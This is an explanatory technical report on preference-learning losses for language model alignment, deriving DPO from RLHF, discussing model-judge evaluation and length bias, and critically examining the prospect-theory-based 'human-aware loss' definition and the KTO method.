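# Why some preference-learning losses work better than others in alignment training

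## Preference data, direct losses and how results are measured

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that uses judgments about which of two answers is better. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually trains it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then uses comparisons. Comparisons are useful because people can often tell which of two answers is safer or more accurate without being able to write the ideal answer themselves. A loss function turns each comparison into a number that training then reduces. Researchers have proposed dozens of these functions, and the papers that introduce them usually report gains over older ones, but the reasons for the gains are much less settled.

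*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these functions, DPO, which is still in everyday use in 2026. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The developers of the Ministral 3 models use an online variant of DPO, in which the model being trained keeps generating new answers for comparison (*Ministral 3*, 2026).

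### Preference pairs and rewards

Preference data consist of pairs, each with a prompt $x$ and two answers, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The label may come from a human rater, but often it comes from a machine or from no judge at all. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, and used the difference in size in place of a judgment. For other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from answers by a pool of 23 open models. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that such choices limit what a model can learn with any loss. If every rejected answer is plainly bad, the model learns coarse lessons about format or refusal and little about subtle errors.

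To get from labels to a training signal, most methods assume something about how the labels arise. The usual assumption is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

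A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward scale for a prompt. Raters tire, disagree and weigh caution against brevity in different ways, but the Bradley-Terry model simplifies all of this to random noise around a single ranking.

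Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, uses the model in two steps. The developer first fits a separate network, the reward model, so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. Then the developer trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

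where the expectation runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself produces. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and the constant $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on answers similar to those it has seen. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well, or collapse onto a handful of them. Developers have mostly optimised this objective with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which has to sample answers, score them and update the policy over and over. That is expensive and often unstable.

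### Deriving DPO

DPO removes both the reward model and the sampling loop. The derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and let the probability of each answer vary freely, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Zhao sets the derivative to zero and finds that, at the optimum, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each answer must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all answers. Hence the optimal policy is

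$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, and a smaller beta makes the shift stronger. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Computing it is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues then read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

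$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The last two terms in the brackets make up the log-ratio of the answer, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Multiplied by beta it is the implicit reward, the score that the policy gives an answer merely by having made it more or less likely than the reference model did. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is beta times the margin:

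$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Put $\beta m$ into the Bradley-Terry formula, ask for the policy that makes the observed labels most likely, and the DPO loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the language model's own probabilities supplying the scores.

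A small example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected answer 0.30, so that it leans the wrong way. After some training the policy gives them 0.25 and 0.20. With beta at 0.1:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen answer | log(0.25 / 0.20) | 0.22 |
| Log-ratio, rejected answer | log(0.20 / 0.30) | −0.41 |
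| Margin | 0.22 − (−0.41) | 0.63 |
| Beta times the margin | 0.1 × 0.63 | 0.063 |
| Loss | −log σ(0.063) | 0.66 |

Before training, the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, about 0.69. The loss has barely moved since then because beta is small, although the policy now ranks the pair correctly. For the loss to treat this pair as a 90% certainty, the margin would have to reach about 22, which means shifting the odds between the two answers by a factor of 3.5 billion. Such a shift is possible because the log-probability of a real answer is a sum over hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and small changes on each of them add up. The margin does not measure whether the chosen answer has become more likely. A policy that gave the two answers probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08 would have the same margin and the same loss, although the chosen answer would be half as likely as under the reference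 model.

### The gradient and the general form

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ alters the loss fastest. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \big(1 - \sigma(\beta m)\big)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

A training step goes against this gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The weight $1 - \sigma(\beta m)$ depends on the margin. It starts at one half, approaches 1 on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong and approaches 0 on pairs that it ranks right by a wide margin. In the example it is 0.48. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left the weight out.

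The margin can also be used with functions other than the logistic loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote a family of losses as $f(\beta m)$, where $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero, so that training begins by widening the margin. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge function $\max(0, 1 - \beta m)$ gives the core of an earlier method, SLiC, and the square $(\beta m - 1)^2$ gives IPO. By the chain rule, the gradient of each loss is $\beta f'(\beta m)$ times the same difference of gradients, the bracket from before. For a given pair, $f$ therefore determines how large the update is and whether it ever falls to zero or reverses direction. The family excludes some well-known losses, such as KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability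 by its length.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model is right, the data cover the answers that matter, and training reaches the true minimum. Tang and colleagues proved a matching equivalence for their general form of the loss, with a reward function that minimises the corresponding loss, so the result is not specific to the logistic loss. They also showed that, on a fixed dataset, the pull these losses exert towards the reference model generally differs from RLHF's KL penalty. These results don't establish which loss works best in practice, so that has to be tested by experiment.

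### How results are measured

Researchers mostly report win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a comparison answer. The judge is usually another language model, because human judging is slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup in which GPT-4 Turbo both writes the comparison answers and acts as the judge. For each instruction, it gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to its own, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities.

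Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters on summaries of Reddit posts produced by DPO and PPO. GPT-4 agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with one another, between 65% and 70% of the time, but its win rates differed from theirs. Humans preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked it to consider conciseness and 47% when the prompt did not, so the prompt's wording changed which method won.

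A model judge is also noisy. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers fifty times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of the pairs. One of them favoured whichever answer came first. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so these figures are near the worst to expect. Averaging over hundreds of prompts largely cancels random flips, but not bias.

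The bias towards long answers affects comparisons of preference losses most directly, because some losses make models wordier than others. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fit a regression that models each of the judge's verdicts as the sum of a term for the model, a term for the difference in length and a term for the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero, which estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. With this length-controlled win rate, the same change of prompt moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous answers (the rank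 correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a regression can separate length from quality only if the model produces both short and long answers. For a model that is always verbose, the adjusted figure may be wrong, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

Controlling for length does not remove a judge's other biases. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges tend to favour models trained on text the judge itself generated. The effect was large when the two judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and close to zero when they were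 GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. If a comparison uses the same training pairs for every loss, this bias should affect all the losses to a similar degree. It is a bigger threat to comparisons between datasets.

Exact-match benchmarks need no judge because they use questions with known answers, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a program checks the result. They reveal little about whether an open-ended answer is clear or useful, and different benchmarks can put different models first. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO under many settings. They ranked the settings by four chat benchmarks with model judges and by seven benchmarks with fixed scoring. The chat benchmarks produced similar rankings, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. The average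 among the fixed benchmarks never exceeded 0.27, which is partly expected because the seven tests cover different skills. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) on the fixed benchmarks was five times the best one on the chat benchmarks.

The loss is a poor predictor of model quality. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, its chat benchmark results were on average closer to those of the worst setting than the best. At the smallest model size, it was the worst setting. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that routes each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. A first run of DPO converged normally but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than it had been after SFT. The developers suspected the mechanisms that balance the load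 between sub-networks, and DPO helped once these were switched off.

Experimenters can measure results more cleanly when they define the true reward themselves, though this requires a toy task. Rafailov and colleagues did this with film reviews, using a classifier's score of how positive each text was as the reward. They plotted each method's reward against its KL divergence, and over 22 runs DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

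### What an explanation has to show

Suppose losses with a certain property tend to perform better. The property explains their success only if changing it alone changes the results, the experimenters tuned the other losses equally well, and the property also predicts results in cases that weren't used to identify it.

Changing one thing at a time is the requirement papers on new methods most easily skip. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that authors often propose several changes together without testing which of them produced the gain. A new preference loss may change the shape of the loss function, the reference model and the treatment of length at once. Comparing existing losses that have a property with those that lack it has the same weakness, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues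 (2024), in *KTO*, compared win rates this way to argue that losses resembling human value judgments do better, but conceded that the question is hard to answer because both groups are so diverse.

Equal tuning matters because the settings can affect results as much as the loss does. Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst DPO settings on the 4-billion-parameter model. (Elo is the chess rating system, and a gap of that size means the better model wins about 84% of direct comparisons.) DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it had started. A new loss with a good learning rate can therefore beat an old loss with a bad one, even if the new loss is no better. Giving every loss the same settings doesn't solve the problem, since those settings may suit one loss and not another. Borrowing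 settings from earlier work doesn't solve it either. For the two largest models, the best of nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine on another.

Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of supposed advances in network design for language modelling that came from better tuning. In an even comparison, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) reports that careful tuning greatly reduced the differences between loss functions. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for preference losses. Many reported advantages disappeared when all the losses shared an SFT stage and each had its own search over beta and learning rate.

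An explanation of why some preference losses work better than others should predict results that aren't yet known, such as those for another dataset, a larger model or an untried loss. Anyone who already knows which losses did best can find a feature they share and build a plausible explanation around it. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalization, a popular technique for training neural networks. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely. Later authors repeated this explanation as fact, although other work suggested that it was wrong. Predicting results for larger models can be especially difficult. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings was similar for their two smallest models and similar among their three largest, but tended to reverse between the two groups.

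## Prospect theory and the definition of a human-aware loss

One explanation for the success of DPO and similar loss functions comes from behavioural economics. People weigh gains and losses unevenly, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the better loss functions weigh a model's answers in a similar way. They call such a function a human-aware loss, or HALO, by analogy with hardware-aware methods, which are designed around a machine's limits.

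### Gains, losses and the value function

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Experiments had shown that people depart from that rule in systematic ways. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its main components.

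The value function turns an outcome into how good or bad it feels. It starts from a reference point, the baseline from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, because people respond to changes rather than to their total wealth. The effect of a change shrinks with distance from the reference point. Winning \$200 instead of \$100 feels like a bigger improvement than winning \$1,200 instead of \$1,100, and the same goes for losses. This is diminishing sensitivity, and it makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. If $d$ is the distance between an outcome and the reference point, the value of the outcome is

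$$d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain}, \qquad -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the curvature and $\lambda$ sets the extra weight on losses. The median estimates were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. With the reference point at zero, a gain of \$100 has a value of $100^{0.88}$, or about 58, and a loss of \$100 has a value of about −129. A gain of \$200 has a value of about 106, which is less than twice the value of a \$100 gain.

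These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student valued a 50% chance of winning \$100 the same as a certain gain of \$36, and a 50% chance of losing \$100 the same as a certain loss of \$42. The value function alone predicts about \$45 in both cases. The theory attributes the difference to a second function, which describes how people distort probabilities.

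Other questions measured loss aversion more directly. To accept an even chance of losing \$100, the students wanted an even chance of winning \$202. One problem also isolated the effect of the reference point. When a possible loss grew from \$20 to \$50, the students wanted the possible gain to rise from \$50 to \$112. When every amount was \$70 higher, so that all the outcomes were gains, they wanted only \$29 more to make up for the same \$30 reduction. Tversky and Kahneman emphasized these patterns and offered the fitted numbers as a compact summary. A minority of people, however, avoid risk with losses as well as with gains.

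### From money to log-probabilities

To apply the theory to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the sum of money with the log-ratio of an answer, measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. They leave out the distortion of probabilities, on the grounds that people don't see a model's full distribution over answers.

The definition begins with a reward, which is the log-ratio times a positive factor $\ell(y)$:

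$$r(x,y) = \ell(y)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the factor is beta, this is the implicit reward. A loss $f$ is human-aware if it can take the form

$$f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $Q$ is a distribution over comparison answers. The reference point is the average reward under $Q$. It is a number, unlike the reference model, which is a network. The function $v_{x,y}$ serves as the value function and can have any non-decreasing shape. The coefficient $a_{x,y}$ can be any nonzero number, and $C$ is a constant. The terms $v_{x,y}$, $a_{x,y}$, $C$ and $\ell$ may all depend on the data, but only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

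The derivation of DPO showed that the log-ratio reflects the true reward at the optimum of the RLHF objective, so it can stand in for an outcome that people care about. But a policy in the middle of training has not reached that optimum. Its log-ratios measure how much training has changed each answer's probability, which may not match how much people like the answer. The comparison with felt gains and losses is therefore weakest during training, when the loss is used.

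### Which losses qualify

DPO fits the definition if the data point is the chosen answer of each pair, $\ell$ is beta and $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected answer. The input to the value function is then $\beta m$, the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. With $v = \log \sigma$, $a = -1$ and $C = 0$, the formula becomes the DPO loss. In the worked example of the previous section, the chosen answer has a reward of 0.022 and the reference point is −0.041, so the chosen answer counts as a gain of 0.063.

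PPO-Clip, the standard form of PPO, takes more work. It handles one token at a time. Let $q$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy before the update, and let the advantage $A$ be an estimate of how much better the token is than what the policy would have produced on average. The loss for the token is

$$-\min\big(qA,\; \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

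where the clip function holds $q$ inside the interval. Once a good token has become more likely by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, raising it further brings no benefit.

In terms of the definition, the token is the answer, the text before it is the prompt, and the earlier policy is the reference model. The outcome is $z = \log q$, so $q = e^z$. The value function is $\min(e^z, 1+\epsilon)$ when the advantage $A$ is positive and $\max(e^z, 1-\epsilon)$ when it is negative. Both functions are non-decreasing, and the coefficient is $-A$ in both cases. The reference point has to be zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues achieve this by defining $Q$ over what the models would write after a finished answer, where the two policies should hardly differ.

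Setting the policy equal to the reference model shows why some losses are not human-aware. Every log-ratio is then zero, and so is every input to the value function, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model is used for both. For DPO, that value is log 2.

Conditional SFT fails this test. It trains a model to imitate good and bad answers alike, each with a special token in front that marks which kind it is, and users of the trained model then supply the "good" token. Its loss is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the marked answers, which varies from model to model. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) fails as well. Its loss on a pair combines a hinge function with an imitation term:

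$$\max(0,\, \delta - h) - \lambda_{\text{reg}} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $h$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, both under the policy. If $\delta$ is 1, the hinge term is 1.41 for a model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.30, and 0.59 for a model with those probabilities reversed. The formula has no reference-model term to cancel this difference.

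### How the definition changed

SLiC's hinge term qualified as human-aware under the definition in the first version of the paper. That definition let almost any score computed from the policy serve as the reward, so Ethayarajh and colleagues could use the plain log-probability $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, with the rejected answer as the reference point. The current version requires the log-ratio, which rules out the hinge term even though the term itself hasn't changed.

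The first version also required the value function to be concave for gains, as in prospect theory, but the current one does not. The paper gives two reasons: some people avoid risk for both gains and losses, and the reward is already a logarithm, so the value function may not be concave when written in terms of it.

PPO-Clip illustrates the second reason. The first version listed it as a human-aware loss, but it does not meet that version's concavity condition because $e^z$ curves upwards between zero and the clipping point. The early proof also has a gap for negative advantages. It used the value function $A\max(e^z, 1-\epsilon)$, which falls as $z$ rises, but the definition required a value function that never falls. The current version closes this gap by allowing coefficients of either sign.

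Neither version requires loss aversion. The current definition keeps the reference point but drops the rest of the value function's shape, so a straight line, $v(z) = z$, is acceptable. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which adapts the idea to continuous control tasks, describes $v$ as ensuring that gains and losses receive different weights, but the definition does not require this.

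### How much the current definition excludes

A definition can explain why some losses do better only if it separates losses that work differently. The derivations below, which are original to this report, test whether Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition of a human-aware loss does this.

IPO is a good test because its squared loss looks nothing like a human value function. With $u = \beta m$, the loss on a pair is $(u-1)^2$. It falls until $u$ reaches 1 and then rises, so a single function that never decreases can't produce it. But the definition allows each data point its own value function. Count both answers of the pair as data points and let the reference point be the average of their two rewards. The chosen answer then sits at $u/2$ above the reference point and the rejected answer at $u/2$ below it. Now split the square into a falling part and a rising part:

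$$(u-1)^2 = \max(0,\, 1-u)^2 + \max(0,\, u-1)^2$$

Assign the falling part to the chosen answer and the rising part to the rejected one. In terms of each answer's own distance $z$ from the reference point, the value functions are

$$v_w(z) = -\max(0,\, 1-2z)^2, \qquad v_l(z) = -\max(0,\, -2z-1)^2$$

Neither value function ever decreases. With coefficients of −1, the two contributions add up to the IPO loss. For example, when $u$ is 3, the chosen answer contributes 0 and the rejected answer contributes 4, for a total of $(3-1)^2$. (If the expectation is over single answers rather than pairs, the coefficients are −2.) IPO is therefore a human-aware loss. It would still be one if the concavity requirement were restored, because both value functions are concave.

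The same split works for any convex function of the margin, since such a function falls until its minimum, if it has one, and then rises. The whole family of losses that Tang and colleagues described meets the definition, as does the hinge function if it is applied to the margin rather than to plain log-probabilities, as in SLiC.

The definition doesn't even specify the direction of training. Because the coefficient can be positive, the DPO loss with its sign reversed also qualifies, and that loss trains a model to prefer the rejected answers.

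The reference point is also a weak condition. The probabilities of all answers add up to one under both models, so if the policy has made some answers more likely, it has made others less likely. Since $Q$ may depend on the policy, we can always choose a $Q$ that mixes an answer of each kind in proportions that make the average reward zero. A loss with no real baseline can therefore still meet the definition.

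This has an odd consequence for imitation. Take a reference point of zero, $v(z) = z$, $\ell = 1$ and $a = -1$. The loss on an answer is

$$-\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary SFT loss. Training can't change the second term, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The sum therefore trains the same model as the SFT loss alone, even though only the sum meets the definition of a human-aware loss. The same applies to conditional SFT if the special token counts as part of the text. Subtracting a term that training can't change would make it a human-aware loss without changing its win rate.

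SLiC's hinge term cannot be converted this way, because the reference model would have to go inside the maximum, where it would change which pairs produce a gradient. Whether a loss meets the definition depends mostly on whether it measures answers relative to a reference model. That may well matter for performance, but it is a much narrower idea than resemblance to human judgment.

### The argument from human biases

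In their abstract, Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of DPO and similar objectives over plain imitation to their being human-aware losses. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. Losses that work well, such as DPO and PPO-Clip, have properties of the human value function.
2. Losses with these properties do better than losses without them.
3. The properties cause the difference.

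DPO's value function, $\log \sigma$, partly resembles the one in prospect theory. It is concave for gains and steeper for losses. In prospect theory, however, losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size, whatever that size is. In DPO, the slope at a loss of size $z$ is $e^z$ times the slope at an equal gain, so the ratio is close to 1 for small changes, reaches 2.25 at $z = 0.81$ and is 7.4 at $z = 2$. DPO also lacks diminishing sensitivity to losses. Its slope rises towards 1 as a loss grows, whereas prospect theory's curve flattens.

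How closely PPO-Clip resembles human loss aversion depends on the clipping interval. For a token with an advantage of 1 and the conventional interval from 0.8 to 1.2, doubling the token's probability adds 0.2 to the value and halving it subtracts 0.5, so the loss is larger than the gain. For their experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues widened the interval to between 0.25 and 4 because that worked best. Doubling the probability then adds 1, while halving it still subtracts 0.5. On good answers, their version of PPO is therefore more sensitive to gains than to losses, the opposite of loss aversion. On bad answers, it is more sensitive to losses, as people are. With an advantage of -1, doubling the probability subtracts 1 and halving it adds 0.5.

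#### The experiment

To test whether human-aware losses do better, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with two human-aware losses (DPO and an offline variant of PPO) and two other losses (conditional SFT and SLiC). The offline PPO had no reward model and never sampled new answers. It gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, and it used the starting model as a fixed reference.

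The experiments used four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three first-generation Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. All were trained on the same mixture of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the SFT target answers, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of these target answers, which made a 50% win rate hard to reach.

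The human-aware losses matched or beat the other two at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above, after correcting for multiple comparisons. Only two of the seven models are that large, and both are Llama models. Only these two reached a 50% win rate, and only with the human-aware losses. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone, so they hardly differed from one another. The authors suggest that stronger starting models, or SFT data less similar to the preference data, might have left more room for improvement.

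Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did clearly worse. The paper interprets its success as evidence that very simple rewards can be enough if the loss has the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others. This result counts against the idea that a model needs a learned reward or explicit pairs. It is weaker evidence for the link with prospect theory, because the two human-aware losses performed differently at the largest size and one of them lacked loss aversion on half of its data.

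The experiment also didn't compare human-aware losses with conventional RLHF, but *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* cites the paper for the claim that methods based on human-aware losses match or outperform traditional RLHF. The contrast is also mistaken, because PPO-Clip, the usual algorithm for RLHF, is itself a human-aware loss.

#### Whether four methods can identify a cause

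Even if human-aware losses do perform better at large sizes, the four methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | Human-aware | Uses a ratio to a reference model | Includes an imitation loss | Lowers the probability of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offline PPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SLiC | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional SFT | No | No | Yes | No |

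The methods that meet the definition are also the only ones that use a reference model and the only ones without an imitation loss. Either difference could account for the result. For example, imitation terms could hold a model close to mediocre training answers, which would produce the same win rates for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

The comparison also includes only four methods. If being human-aware made no difference and all rankings were equally likely, the two human-aware losses would still take the top two places one time in six. Testing more prompts or model sizes would make the ranking of these four more reliable, but it wouldn't add losses to the comparison. The significance tests therefore support conclusions about DPO, offline PPO, SLiC and conditional SFT, but not about human-aware and other losses in general.

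The training settings weaken the comparison further. All the methods used the same settings except those unique to each, and the learning rate came from the original DPO paper, so it may have suited DPO best. Offline PPO was adjusted for stability, including with a KL penalty and a separate network to estimate the value of each partial answer. The proof that PPO-Clip is human-aware covers only the clipped loss, not these additions. Ethayarajh and colleagues also simplified SLiC. The original method sampled answers from the reference model for the imitation term, but they used the SFT data instead because sampling was slow.

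Ethayarajh and colleagues are more careful about this than their abstract suggests. They concede that the two groups are too diverse for a clear verdict, and they write that no single human-aware loss is best everywhere. They also expect the value function for text to differ from the one for money, and leave open what it would be. If they are right, a loss could closely resemble the 1992 curve and still misrepresent how readers value answers.

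A stronger test of the causal claim would keep one loss function and change one property at a time, such as the reference point or the curvature for losses. The paper's method, KTO, makes this possible because it builds these properties into the loss function as separate parts.

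## KTO: which parts of a prospect-theoretic loss matter

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) combines an S-shaped value function, a reference point and separate weights for good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues changed these parts one at a time to see how much each matters.

### The loss, term by term

Let $r$ be the log-ratio of an answer, here without beta, and let $z_0$ be the reference point. The value of an answer is

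$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the answer's label. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going below zero. The loss falls when good answers become more likely than under the reference model and when bad answers become less likely.

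KTO replaces the power function of prospect theory with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the power function's exponent made training numerically unstable. Both functions are S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. The constant beta, 0.1 by default, comes from the KL penalty in DPO, but in KTO it describes a person's attitude to risk. A higher beta makes the curve flatten sooner, which represents someone who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses.

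DPO uses the rejected answer as its reference point. KTO assumes that people compare an answer with everything the model might have written, so its reference point, $z_0$, is the policy's average log-ratio, which is its KL divergence from the reference model. In the earlier example, a good answer goes from a probability of 0.20 to 0.25 and a bad one from 0.30 to 0.20. If we treat all other answers as a single answer that goes from 0.50 to 0.55, the KL divergence is 0.027.

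| Quantity | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.223 | −0.405 |
| Distance from the baseline in the right direction | 0.196 | 0.433 |
| Distance times beta | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Value, with weights of 1 | 0.505 | 0.511 |
| Loss | 0.495 | 0.489 |

Both losses were 0.5 before training.

The baseline has a smaller role than the formula suggests, because training treats $z_0$ as a constant. With $t = \beta(r - z_0)$, the gradient of the loss on a good answer is

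$$-\lambda_D\, \beta\, \sigma(t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

and on a bad answer it has the opposite sign and the weight $\lambda_U$. A different baseline can make an update larger or smaller but can't reverse it. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that if a model raises the probability of a good answer in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what makes the answer good. But the gradient has no term that favours a lower KL divergence. Any such pressure has to come indirectly, through the size of later updates.

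In practice, KTO replaces the KL divergence in its baseline with an estimate, because sampling from the policy is slow. It pairs each prompt in a training batch with an answer to some other prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the resulting bias, arguing that people also give too much weight to answers they have seen recently. But pairing a question about tax law with an answer about cooking measures how training has changed the probability of irrelevant text. If the mismatched answers were samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio could never be positive, so the estimate would stay at zero however far the policy had moved. Real mismatched answers need not behave this way, but the estimate can still be far from the actual KL divergence.

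### Results against DPO

To compare KTO and DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer for KTO. After SFT, the two losses had similar win rates at every size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Without SFT, DPO also made answers much longer, while KTO kept their length about the same.

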